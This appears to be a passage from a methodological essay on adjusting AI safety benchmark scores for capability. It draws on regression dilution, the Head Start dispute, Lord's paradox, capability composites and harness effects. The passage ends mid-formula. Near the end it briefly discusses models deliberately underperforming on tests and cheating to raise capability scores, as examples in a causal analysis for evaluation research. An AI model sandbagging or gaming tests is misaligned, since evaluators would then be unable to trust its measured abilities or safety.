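The λ in this formula is the reliability within a family, which is usually lower than the reliability across the whole panel. If scores within each family have a variance of 100, of which 20 is error, the reliability within a family is 0.8. In a panel with equal numbers from each family, the difference between the two family means adds another 100 to the variance, so the reliability across the panel is 180/200, or 0.9. Using 0.9 in the formula gives an expected gap of 2 capability points instead of 4.

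Buckets make the problem worse, because models in the same bucket can have different scores. If scores in both families follow a normal distribution and the researcher compares all models between 40 and 60, A's models in that range average about 52.8 and B's about 47.2. The gap in true capability grows from 4 points to 8.4, and the spurious gap in misbehavior grows to 4.2.

This reasoning assumes that a model's family average is the best available information about its capability apart from its score. But the model's size is often known too. If the models from A that score 50 are its small models, and A's small models average 50, there is no reason to expect their true capability to be 52. The bias then depends on how much the two families' averages differ among models of similar size.

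### Adjusting the group averages gives the same answer

A researcher could instead keep every model and regress misbehavior on the capability score and an indicator for family. Average misbehavior differs by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points between the families. Regression dilution reduces the slope within each family from 0.5 to 0.4, so the regression attributes only 0.4 × 20 = 8 points to capability and the other 2 to family. With M for misbehavior and b for the slope within families, both methods estimate

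$$(\bar M_A-\bar M_B)-b\,(\bar C_A-\bar C_B).$$

The psychologist Robert Thorndike showed in *Regression Fallacies in the Matched Groups Experiment* (1942) that regression to the mean creates systematic differences between matched groups whenever they come from populations that differ in the characteristics under study. The size and direction of these differences depend on how far apart the populations are on the matching variable and on the outcome, and on how strongly the two correlate.

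Thorndike proposed matching on predicted true scores instead. In the example, that would pair a model from A that scores 47.5 with a model from B that scores 52.5, since Kelley's equation predicts a true capability of 50 for both. The remedy depends on knowing λ, the reliability within families. If λ were really 0.9, these pairs would differ by 2.5 points of true capability in B's favor. Matching on raw scores would leave a slightly smaller gap, 2 points in A's favor. Kahneman reported in 1965 that psychologists had largely ignored Thorndike's caution and still matched on observed scores.

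### Successive generations of models

Comparisons over time are especially prone to this bias, because new models are usually more capable than old ones. Suppose an old generation has an average capability score of 50 and a new one 70, with a reliability of 0.8 within each. At a matched score of 60, the expected true capability is 58 for the old models and 62 for the new ones. If safety rises by half a point per point of capability, the new generation looks 2 points safer at equal capability, even if developers learned nothing about safety in between. Matching each generation to the next this way would show a steady rise in safety, totaling 8 points over five generations. On a test where safety falls with capability, the same procedure would show safety getting steadily worse.

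Leaked test questions bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If they add 4 points to every new model's score, the new generation's true average is 66 instead of 70, and a new model that scores 60 has an expected true capability of 58, the same as an old model with that score. The two errors cancel here only by coincidence, so removing the leaked questions and changing nothing else would bring the bias back.

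The models that can be matched across generations tend to be the strongest old models and the weakest new ones, so the comparison may set a former flagship against a small, cheap model that its developer trained to imitate a larger one. Any effect of that training on safety would look like a difference between generations.

### The Head Start dispute

In 1969 this statistical problem became part of a public argument over Head Start, an American preschool program for poor children. The Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University had evaluated the program for the federal government without test scores from before the children enrolled. They sampled 104 centers and matched each former participant they studied, by then in one of the first three grades, with a child at the same school of the same age, race, sex, grade and kindergarten attendance. They concluded that Head Start had virtually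 no effect on cognitive test scores.

Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher replied in 1970 that such evaluations are biased against the program. Head Start served the neediest children, while the untreated children available for comparison often had higher average ability. Matching would then pair treated children with comparison children of higher true ability, for the same reason that it pairs models from B with stronger models from A. They described "systematic biases in the direction of making the compensatory program look deleterious," and said that analysis of covariance (a regression with an indicator for treatment) and partial correlation have the same biases.

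*Conditions for the Presence or Absence of a Bias in Treatment Effect* (Barnow, 1972) expresses the argument algebraically and illustrates it with a simulation of 2,000 children. True ability averaged 4 in the treated group and 6 in the comparison group, the pretest had a reliability of 0.5 within each group, and the program had no effect. The formula predicts an apparent effect of 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1, and the regression estimate was −0.9955.

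Victor Cicirelli, the evaluation's lead author, answered that the two groups differed only slightly in socioeconomic status, so any artifact would be small. John Evans and Jeffry Schiller, who also defended the study, argued that artifacts should be minimal when evaluators match on traits such as sex, race and kindergarten attendance. Barnow rejected both replies. A small difference in socioeconomic status can go with a large difference in ability, depending on how the two are related, and it would have been better to match on socioeconomic status too.

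Barnow also thought that Campbell and Erlebacher had claimed too much. Their model assumes that Head Start children came from a less able population, and nobody can test that assumption when families choose whether to take part. If a program admits children based on the pretest itself, the bias disappears, because membership then adds no information about ability beyond the pretest score. In Barnow's simulations, the estimated effect was 0.019 when children were admitted based on the pretest and −1.28 when they entered because their true ability was low.

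Later researchers tried to settle the matter by modeling the measurement error. Magidson (1977), in *Toward a Causal Model Approach for Adjusting for Preexisting Differences*, reanalyzed some of the data and found small positive effects, but called the model only one of many possible models. Bentler and Woodward (1978), in *A Head Start Reevaluation*, fitted other plausible models to the same data and could not reject an effect of zero. Magidson and Sorbom (1980), in *Adjusting for Confounding Factors in Quasi-Experiments*, treated the two groups as separate populations, reported a better fit than any previous model, and concluded that the results did not support the original evaluators' strong inferences. By then, officials had used the negative findings to justify phasing out the summer programs.

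These reanalyses don't agree on an estimate, though they don't flatly contradict one another, since a failure to reject zero is compatible with a small benefit. Correcting for error requires assumptions about how the groups differed before the program, and the data could not show which assumptions were right. Safety researchers face much the same problem when they compare two developers' models after training.

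### Lord's paradox

Testing both groups before and after an intervention gives each group its own baseline, but Frederic Lord showed in 1967 that analysts may still disagree about how to adjust for it. He imagined a university that weighs its students in September and June to study the effects of its dining halls. Individual weights fluctuate, but the girls' distribution of weights is the same in both months, and so is the boys'.

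One statistician compares average changes and finds no difference, because neither sex's average weight changed. Another uses the same data to compare boys and girls with the same September weight, and finds that the boys gained more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that girls average 55 kilograms in both months and boys 75, and that among students of the same sex, each extra kilogram in September predicts 0.8 extra kilograms in June. Then girls who weighed 65 kilograms in September average 63 in June, while boys who weighed 65 average 67, so the second statistician reports a difference of 4 kilograms.

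The same thing can happen with two model families tested for safety before and after an update by their developers.

| | Family A | Family B | A minus B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average safety score before the update | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Average safety score after the update | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Average change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score after, for models that scored 50 before | 52 | 48 | 4 |

Either analysis could be right about the effect of the updates. If neither update did anything, and models with extreme scores moved toward their family's average only because the safety test is noisy, then the correct answer is zero and the 4 points are an artifact of matching on a noisy baseline. Suppose instead that the test has no error, and that an ordinary update moves any model a fifth of the way toward a score of 50. Family A should then have fallen to 58 and family B risen to 42. A did 2 points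 better than that and B did 2 points worse, so A's update was better by 4 points, a difference that the comparison of changes misses.

Paul Holland and Donald Rubin argued in the 1980s that both of Lord's statisticians are correct if they are only describing the data. A causal claim also requires an assumption about what the students would have weighed otherwise, and that assumption cannot be tested with the data. O'Connor had already written in *Unraveling Lord's Paradox* (1973) that the adjustment depends on what would have happened under other circumstances, and that different assumptions may give conflicting estimates. For the two families, the missing information is how each would have scored with a different update or none.

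Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed methods for reasoning about causes with diagrams, went further in 2016, arguing that once researchers commit to a causal diagram, it determines whether they should adjust. In the original example, sex affects a student's initial weight, which affects the final weight. On his reading, both statisticians were right, because the first estimated the total effect of sex on weight gain and the second estimated the direct effect, which does not pass through initial weight. In a variant where heavier students tend to choose one dining hall and lighter students the other, initial weight affects both diet and final weight. Estimating the effect of diet then requires adjusting for initial weight, so only the second statistician is right. The equivalent for language models is a developer choosing which update to give a model based on its initial safety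 score.

Senn (2019), in *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing*, objects that even there the second statistician is right only under an assumption that cannot be tested with the data, and that the standard error would still be wrong. The objection also applies to the two families. However many models each family contains, there are only two developers and two updates, so the data cannot show how much two updates would normally differ.

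*Lord's 'paradox' explained* (Tennant, Tomova and colleagues, 2023) challenges the view that the two statisticians answer different questions. It argues that both methods can target the same causal effect, but that each has its own bias, typically in opposite directions. Comparing changes can shrink or reverse the estimate when the groups differed at baseline, because subtraction removes the whole baseline score even if only part of it would have carried over to the later score. Adjusting for the baseline can inflate the estimate when the baseline contains measurement error. Shiffrin argues in *Lord's Paradox* that the students' weights in the original example were fluctuating, so a method that finds a gain is misleading.

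Tennant and colleagues recommend measuring the baseline several times to reduce the error. This is much easier with language models than with students, because researchers can retest the unmodified models on fresh questions before any update. Suppose that, within each family, models that scored one point higher on the first test score only 0.8 points higher on the second, on average. Then noise alone explains the pattern in the table, and comparing changes in score is the better guide. If the difference is nearly a full point, the movement after the update was real. This check covers only error that varies between runs, and it can't show how the models would have responded to a different update.

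Random assignment changes which method to prefer. Suppose a developer randomly splits one family of models into two groups that will receive different updates, and the first group happens to score 4 points higher beforehand. With a reliability of 0.8, the expected difference on a second test is only 3.2 points, so subtracting the baseline makes the first group appear to lose 0.8 points relative to the other even if both updates do nothing. The statistician Martin Bland makes this point about clinical trials, where researchers often subtract the baseline because they believe it removes chance imbalance. Adjusting for the baseline gives the right answer here because both groups regress toward the same average.

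### What matching discards

Matched comparisons leave out every model without a counterpart. Suppose two equally large families have normally distributed capability scores, with averages of 60 and 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Only about 32% of the models in each family can be paired at the same score, so twenty models from each would give about six pairs. If misbehavior varies between models of equal capability with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference across six pairs has a standard error of nearly 6 points. An error that large makes it hard to detect either the spurious gap of 2 points or a real difference of 5.

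We also learn little about typical members of either family, because the pairs match the less capable models in A with the more capable models in B. When the groups are successive generations, the most capable new models have no match, and their safety often matters most.

Two models with the same total score can differ in specific skills, even if the score is perfectly reliable. Suppose one model scores 85 on knowledge and 55 on tool use, and another scores 55 on knowledge and 85 on tool use. Both average 70, so they match. If resistance to planted instructions rises by half a point per point of tool use and does not depend on knowledge, the second model will score 15 points higher on safety even if both had the same safety training. Matching on each skill separately would prevent this, but it would leave even fewer pairs.

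### When matching is still informative

The bias is small when the groups have similar average capability. With averages of 52 and 48 and a reliability of 0.9 within each group, matched models differ in true capability by 0.4 points on average, which would change misbehavior by 0.2 points in the example. Researchers can report the average capability of each whole group, not just of the matched models, so that readers can judge how large the bias might be.

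A large enough gap can also survive a pessimistic guess about reliability. Written in terms of the slope b that one can observe within families, the spurious gap is

$$b\,\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,(\mu_A-\mu_B).$$

If the slope is 0.4 and the groups' averages are 20 points apart, λ would have to be about 0.35 for random error to explain a 15-point gap in misbehavior. Few benchmarks are likely to be that unreliable, even within a family. To explain a 2-point gap, λ would only have to fall to 0.8.

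Undercorrection can explain a gap in only one direction. If misbehavior rises with capability, undercorrection makes the matched models from the stronger family look worse, so it cannot explain a result in which they misbehave less. Similarly, a clear benefit in the Westinghouse evaluation would have been convincing despite the bias that Campbell and Erlebacher described.

Knowing how models were selected for a treatment can help more than having a better capability score. Suppose a developer gives extra refusal training to every model that scores below 60 on a benchmark and to no others. A regression that adjusts for that same score then has no bias from measurement error, provided that the relation is linear, as in Barnow's case of children admitted by pretest. Matching is impossible with such a cutoff because no model with the extra training shares a score with a model without it. Barnow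 also cites a result that this design is about 9/25 as efficient as a randomized experiment of the same size, so it needs nearly three times as many observations for the same precision.

Matching works if the developer chooses at random among models with the same benchmark score, even if it chooses weak models more often than strong ones. If the researcher adjusts for a different benchmark from the one the developer used, the bias can return, and its size depends on how reliable the two benchmarks are.

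## How the choice of capability composite changes the result

Even without random error, a capability score depends on which benchmarks go into it. Two researchers who adjust the same safety scores for different but sensible capability composites may disagree about which models are unusually safe.

### How researchers build composites

The simplest composite is an average of standardized scores, like the one Wang and colleagues made from MMLU and GPQA. Standardizing keeps a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating the average. But it gives full weight to a benchmark on which nearly every model scores near the maximum, where the remaining differences are mostly noise.

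Ren and colleagues used a first principal component instead, which takes its weights from the data. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the weights are equal and the component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

Ren and colleagues' 12 benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.675. The formula then gives 70%, almost exactly the share they found. A share of that size is therefore mostly another way of expressing the average correlation, and it does not show that a single ability produces all the scores.

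The first principal component also gives more weight to an ability that several tests measure. Suppose three knowledge tests correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.4 with a test of tool use. The first component gives the tool-use test only 59% as much weight as each knowledge test, and its correlation with the tool-use test is just 0.56. It still accounts for 76% of the variance, which can make it look like a strong general factor.

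The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with a further problem, which is that most models have taken only some of the benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, who assume that each model has a single capability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* writes the capability of model m as C_m and the difficulty of benchmark b as D_b. With α_b for the slope, the basic S-curve is

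$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Suppose the slopes are all 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 73% on it, so X has a capability of 1. X scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 2. Model Y has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is 2, higher than X's.

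Now suppose X's developer had trained it specifically for the hard benchmark, and X scored 50% there too. The benchmark's estimated difficulty falls from 2 to 1, and Y's estimated capability falls with it, although Y's own result hasn't changed. If safety rises with capability, Y now looks safer than expected. In the real index, many models link the benchmarks, so one specially trained model would matter much less, but the scale could still shift if many developers trained their models this way. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies capability and that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks.

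### Missing scores, reasoning settings and test harnesses

Building a composite takes many small decisions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. It includes benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. When a model has results at several reasoning settings, the analysis uses the best one. It fills in each missing score with an estimate from the five most similar models.

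Filling gaps this way hides unusual strengths. If a model is exceptionally good at using tools but has no tool-use score, the estimate comes from models that resemble it on other benchmarks and misses that strength. The alternative is to drop incomplete rows. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this with a leaderboard of 548 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Those 96 are frontier systems on which someone had run the newer tests of professional work, so any conclusion applies only to that group. Epoch's index has a milder form of the same imbalance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that coverage of smaller models is spottier because Epoch prioritizes evaluating frontier ones.

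Using the capability score from a model's best reasoning setting distorts the adjustment when the safety test used a different setting. Suppose a model scores 40 on capability when it answers immediately and 60 when it reasons at length, and it had to answer immediately in the safety test. On the line 30 + 0.5C from the first section, using 60 instead of 40 raises its predicted safety score from 50 to 60, even though it could not reason at length during that test.

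The harness, which is the software that runs a test, can matter even more. Among other things, it determines what a model can remember from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments where they have to work out the rules. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the same model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

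TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Press reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's result came from the standard harness. Sol's performance also depended on the set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

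If ARC-AGI-3 were the whole capability score and the safety score rose half a point for each capability point, the choice of harness would change Astra's residual by 18.6 points. If ARC-AGI-3 were instead one of twelve percentage scores in a plain average, the change would be about 1.6 points. Running every model in one harness prevents the worst mismatches, but researchers still have to choose which one. The best choice is probably the harness most like the one in the safety test. For example, if agents keep their reasoning between steps during the safety test, their capability scores should come from a harness that lets them do the same.

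### How much the residuals change

The six invented models from the first section illustrate how a modest disagreement between composites can change the result. Suppose a second composite, C₂, gives more weight to tool use than the original, now called C₁. Ash is good at using tools and Elm is good at exams, so C₂ swaps their scores and leaves the other four models' scores unchanged.

| Model | Safety score S | C₁ | Residual with C₁ | C₂ | Residual with C₂ |
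|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ash | 56 | 40 | +6 | 60 | −4 |
| Birch | 46 | 40 | −4 | 40 | −3.25 |
| Cedar | 63 | 60 | +3 | 60 | +3 |
| Elm | 53 | 60 | −7 | 40 | +3.75 |
| Fir | 75 | 80 | +5 | 80 | +4.25 |
| Larch | 67 | 80 | −3 | 80 | −3.75 |

Changing the composite moves Ash from first to last and Elm from last to second. The composites correlate at 0.75, and safety correlates highly with both (0.86 and 0.92), yet the two sets of residuals correlate at only 0.04. The partial correlation between S and the second safety test J rises from 0.10 to 0.71. In a regression that includes capability, the effect of extra refusal training falls from 8.3 points to −0.75.

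The agreement between two sets of residuals depends on three correlations. With r₁ and r₂ for the correlation of safety with each composite, and r₁₂ for the correlation between the composites, it is

$$\mathrm{corr}(R_1,R_2)=\frac{1-r_1^2-r_2^2+r_1r_2r_{12}}{\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}}.$$

When safety correlates equally with both composites, at r, this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{corr}(R_1,R_2)=1-\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}\,(1-r_{12}).$$

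The fraction multiplies any disagreement between the composites. It is 0.19 when r is 0.4, 1.8 when r is 0.8, and 4.3 when r is 0.9.

| Correlation between composites | Agreement of residuals, r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.43 | −0.36 |

The choice of composite matters most for safety tests whose scores rise steeply with capability, which are also the tests that seem most in need of adjustment. At r = 0.8, if the residuals are normally distributed, the two composites put a model on opposite sides of the line 14%, 28% or 36% of the time, reading down the table. For a test that barely correlates with capability, nearly any composite gives the same residuals, because there is little to subtract.

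### Does one dimension describe capability?

The correlation between two capability composites depends on the correlations between their benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. With these values, an average of five mathematics benchmarks would correlate at 0.82 with an average of five coding benchmarks. Adding more benchmarks to each average would raise this correlation, but not above 0.68/0.79, or 0.86. At that limit, if safety correlated at 0.8 with both averages, the safety residuals from adjusting for each average would correlate at 0.75.

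These medians are rough. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common. Epoch also warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will correlate highly, since models released years apart rank the same way on almost any benchmark. The index correlates with its component benchmarks at a median of 0.90 (range 0.46 to 0.96), but each of those benchmarks helps determine the index.

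In Epoch's principal component analysis, the first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was borderline when compared with random data of the same shape. It had positive weights on agent benchmarks, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights on vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

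Even a small second dimension can distort an adjustment if it coincides with a developer. Write g for general capability and h for Claudiness, and suppose a safety test for agents depends on both:

$$S=\beta_1 g+\beta_2 h+U.$$

Adjusting for g alone leaves β₂h + U. If safety scores rise by 3 points per standard deviation of h, and one developer's models average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean while another's average 1.5 below, h alone makes the first developer's models look 9 points safer. Someone comparing developers might credit the first developer's safety training for that gap. Nobody has shown that Claudiness affects any safety test this way, but the possibility is a reason to include agent benchmarks in the composite when the safety test involves agents.

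The dominant dimension may reflect model size rather than ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed 19 reasoning tasks on the OpenLLM Leaderboard. One factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and model size predicted 47% of the variation in that factor. Removing the effect of size from every task lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns argues that the factor is a proxy for model size.

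That is only partly convincing, because more than half of the factor's variation was unrelated to size. Kearns's alternative let size influence the factors and also transformed the scores to allow for an S-curve. The dominant factor then split into two, with 41% and 36% of the common variance. But transforming the scores without including size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the transformation seems to have caused it. Zhu found that a similar transformation had the opposite effect on newer models, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

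Suppose a general factor correlates at about 0.69 (the square root of 0.47) with model size, and safety correlates at 0.8 with each. The safety residuals after adjusting for the general factor would then correlate at only 0.45 with those after adjusting for size. A model that is safer than others of similar ability may therefore not be safer than others of similar size. In Zhu's data, release date was also related to the first factor and predicted about half of its variation.

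Researchers don't agree on how many factors there are, either. Kearns retained five. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three and eight, and notes that the number depends on the rule for keeping factors as well as on the data. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six structures for answers from more than 4,000 models. The table shows how poorly each structure fits the observed correlations (RMSEA, where lower is better) and how well it predicts answers left out of the fitting (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

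| Assumed structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Separate but correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

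The most flexible structure fits the correlations most closely but predicts held-out answers poorly, which suggests overfitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer a structure with a general ability plus unrelated specific ones, and the table supports them. However, the structure with no general ability predicts held-out answers just as well, so prediction alone would not have been enough to choose between the two. If their preferred structure is right, adjusting for the general ability leaves every specific ability in the residual.

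Zhu reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Four of the study's twelve benchmarks are proxies for paid professional work. These four did not form a separate factor, since a comparison with random data supported only one factor for all twelve. But when Zhu predicted each of the four from the other benchmarks, an average of those benchmarks explained 77% of the variance and a three-factor version explained 81%. The three-factor version was clearly better with linear methods but worse than the average with decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall. A single index seems to miss a little information about capability, which matters if the safety test draws on what is missing.

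### Chatbot Arena as alignment and as capability

Researchers disagree on which scores measure capability. Ren and colleagues counted Chatbot Arena's user ranking among the alignment benchmarks, but *PropensityBench* used the same ranking, by then called LMArena, as its measure of capability.

In the first study, a model does well if users like it more than its benchmark scores would predict, because that surplus is a positive residual on an alignment test. If one adjusted safety for the Arena rating instead, and safety rose with the rating, the same votes would raise the model's expected safety and so lower its residual.

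*PropensityBench* reported a correlation of about 0.10 across 12 models and concluded that general capability is largely decoupled from safety. (This is described in the text as capability's correlation with safety, but in a caption as its correlation with the tendency to misbehave, so even the sign is unclear.) A weak relation is plausible because every scenario includes a harmful tool that would complete the task, and choosing it takes no special skill. But with 12 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.64.

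We can also infer very little from this result about other measures of capability. Suppose the Arena rating correlated with Ren and colleagues' composite at 0.621 among these models, as it did among theirs. A correlation of 0.10 between safety and the rating would then be compatible with any correlation from −0.72 to 0.84 between safety and the composite. *PropensityBench* supports the narrower claim that its safety score had little relation to users' votes.

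### The reply from intelligence research

Psychologists have argued for a century about which tests belong in a battery, and some of their findings are reassuring. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues in which different batteries of mental tests yielded general factors that correlated above 0.95. Wainer argued in 1976 that the weights in a composite often matter little, because equal weights predict nearly as well as the best ones.

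Wainer's point about weights also applies to residuals. Suppose twelve benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.73, Epoch's overall median. Doubling the weight of six of them gives a composite that correlates at 0.998 with the plain average. If safety correlates at 0.8 with both composites, the two sets of safety residuals correlate at 0.997. Under the same assumption, dropping six benchmarks lowers the correlation between residuals only to 0.97, but replacing all twelve with a single benchmark lowers it to 0.76. Researchers should therefore worry much more about using only one benchmark than about how to weight a dozen.

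The finding about general factors applies less well to capability composites, for two reasons. First, those correlations are between factors in a statistical model that separates out measurement error. Composites of actual scores include that error, so they correlate less strongly. Two composites that measure the same ability with a reliability of 0.9 correlate at 0.9. If safety correlates at 0.8 with each, the safety residuals left after adjusting for one composite correlate at 0.82 with those left after adjusting for the other. Second, the test batteries were broad. Composites of two separate sets of six benchmarks would correlate at 0.94 if every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.73, but capability scores in safety research are often narrower. Wang and colleagues' composite has two components, both exams, and *PropensityBench* used a single rating.

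There is also less reason to expect a stable general factor in language models than in people, because developers know which benchmarks matter and train for them. Krakauer found that the first component of four benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 64% among models from September 2024 onward. The drop is at best a hint of specialization, because the second figure comes from just four models, and with so few the first component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated.

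Narrowing the range of models can make two capability composites correlate less without reducing the agreement between the safety residuals they produce. Suppose the composites correlate at 0.95 and safety correlates with each at 0.8. If the spread of general capability halves while everything else stays the same, the correlation between the composites falls to 0.83 and safety's correlation with each falls to 0.53. Adjusting for capability then changes the safety scores less, so the correlation between the residuals rises slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93.

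A high correlation between two capability composites can be misleading if their disagreement is concentrated in one developer's models, as Claudiness suggests it might be. Suppose two composites correlate at 0.95 and differ only in how they place one developer's models, which make up a fifth of the panel. The second composite then places those models 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first does, relative to everyone else's. If safety correlates at 0.8 with both composites, switching from the first to the second raises that developer's average residual, relative to the others, by slightly more than one standard deviation of the residuals.

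### Specification curves

Several composites are usually defensible, so a researcher can run the analysis with all of them and plot a specification curve, a method that Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed. The researcher computes the result for every reasonable combination of choices and plots the results from smallest to largest. Marks below each point show which choices produced it, so a reader can see which ones change the result. Three sets of benchmarks, three weighting schemes, two ways of handling missing scores, two reasoning settings and two harnesses already make 72 combinations.

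A small version for the six invented models uses C₁, C₂ and the average of the two, each with regression and with matching. These are the estimates for the extra refusal training:

| Estimated effect | Composite | Method |
|---:|---|---|
| −0.75 | C₂ | Regression |
| +3.0 | Average | Matching |
| +3.9 | Average | Regression |
| +8.3 | C₁ | Regression |
| +10.0 | C₁ | Matching |

Matching on C₂ gives no estimate because no untrained model has the same C₂ score as a trained one. Switching composites changes the estimate by about 9 points, while switching between regression and matching changes it by less than 2. The debate should therefore be about whether the safety test depends more on exam knowledge or on tool use, rather than about the statistical method.

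Before the analysis, Zhu predicted that removing the effect of release date would lower the first factor's share of the common variance by at least 15 percentage points. In the planned main analysis, across model configurations, the drop was 14.9 points, so Zhu reported the prediction as failed. The drop was 24.1 points with one row per base model and 16.5 in a subsample of models with known training compute. Adjusting that subsample for compute as well as date reduced the drop to 9.3 points. The interval for the main analysis ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so sampling error was a larger problem than any of these choices.

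A researcher can test whether an entire curve could be due to chance by assigning the training labels to models at random, recomputing all the results, and repeating this many times. If the real median effect is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shuffling has to account for how the models are related, or the test will overstate the evidence against chance.

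The proportion of positive results on a curve is not the probability that the effect is positive, because the combinations all use the same models and anyone can shift the proportion by adding ten variants of a favorite composite. The points may also share the same bias. For example, if every composite has a reliability of 0.8, every adjustment leaves part of capability's effect in place, and a narrow curve will make a wrong answer look robust.

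A curve should therefore include only composites that suit the safety test. To build a cybersecurity version of its index, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks because the general index contained almost none on that subject (*Domain-specific ECI*). If a safety test measures whether agents complete harmful hacking tasks, most variants of the general index would miss the relevant skill in the same way, so their agreement would not be evidence that the adjustment had worked.

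## When the behavior being measured also changes the capability score

Adjusting for a capability composite can mislead even when the composite covers all the right skills, because a model's safety training or its behavior during the capability test may have changed its capability score. Whether to adjust then depends on how training, behavior and capability scores affect one another, which researchers can rarely determine from the scores alone.

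### Three causal roles for capability

Suppose models with extra safety training score 8 points higher on safety than models without it, and 10 points higher on capability. Among models with the same training, safety rises by half a point per capability point. A regression that includes capability therefore attributes 5 of the 8 points to capability and the other 3 to the training. Three different situations could produce these numbers.

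| Role of capability | Causal diagram | Example | True effect of the training |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Common cause | capability → training, capability → safety, training → safety | The developer chose its strongest models for the training | 3 |
| Step between training and safety | training → capability → safety, training → safety | The training taught models to reason for longer, so they recognize more harmful requests | 8 |
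| Outcome of the behavior | training → behavior → capability score | The training stopped models from deliberately doing badly on tests, which is the behavior the safety test measures | 8 |

When capability is a common cause, the chosen models would have been 5 points safer anyway, so adjusting for capability removes those points and gives the right answer.

When training improves safety partly by changing capability, the training produced all 5 points, and adjusting for capability removes part of its effect. The remaining 3 points are the effect that does not pass through capability, provided nothing else influences both capability and safety. Someone may want that number, but it doesn't measure how much safer the training made a developer's models.

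In the last row, true capability is the same in both groups. The scores differ only because the trained models stopped holding back, so subtracting 5 points for capability is a mistake.

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, sort variables this way for regression in general. A common cause is a good control. A step on the causal path is a bad control when estimating the total effect, and so is a variable that reflects that step, as a benchmark score reflects capability. An effect of the outcome is also a bad control, although adjusting for it still allows a valid test of whether the treatment has any effect at all. That test is no longer valid if the training also changes true capability, because the capability score is then a *collider*, a variable with two causes, and adjusting for a collider creates an association between its causes.

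Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate the effect of schooling on wages. Ability influences both, so they want to adjust for it, but schooling also raises scores on an ability test taken in adulthood. Adjusting for that test removes part of schooling's effect, but if they ignore ability, they credit schooling with wages that able people would have earned anyway. A test taken before the schooling would be better, and the equivalent for language models is a capability score measured before safety training.

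This problem remains even when an analysis makes no causal claims. *Adjustments and their Consequences* (Greenland and Pearl, 2010) analyzes how adjusting for a third variable alters a dependence, "whether that dependence is causal or purely predictive." A residual still correctly describes a model's safety compared with others that have the same capability *score*, but if behavior has changed the scores, those models may have quite different capabilities.

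### A tendency to cheat that raises the score

Let M be a model's tendency to cheat on tests, so that higher values are worse. Suppose M has nothing to do with true capability θ, both have a variance of 1, and cheating raises the capability score:

$$C=\theta+0.5M.$$

The variance of C is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and its covariance with M is 0.5. Regressing M on C gives a slope of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, so the adjusted cheating score is

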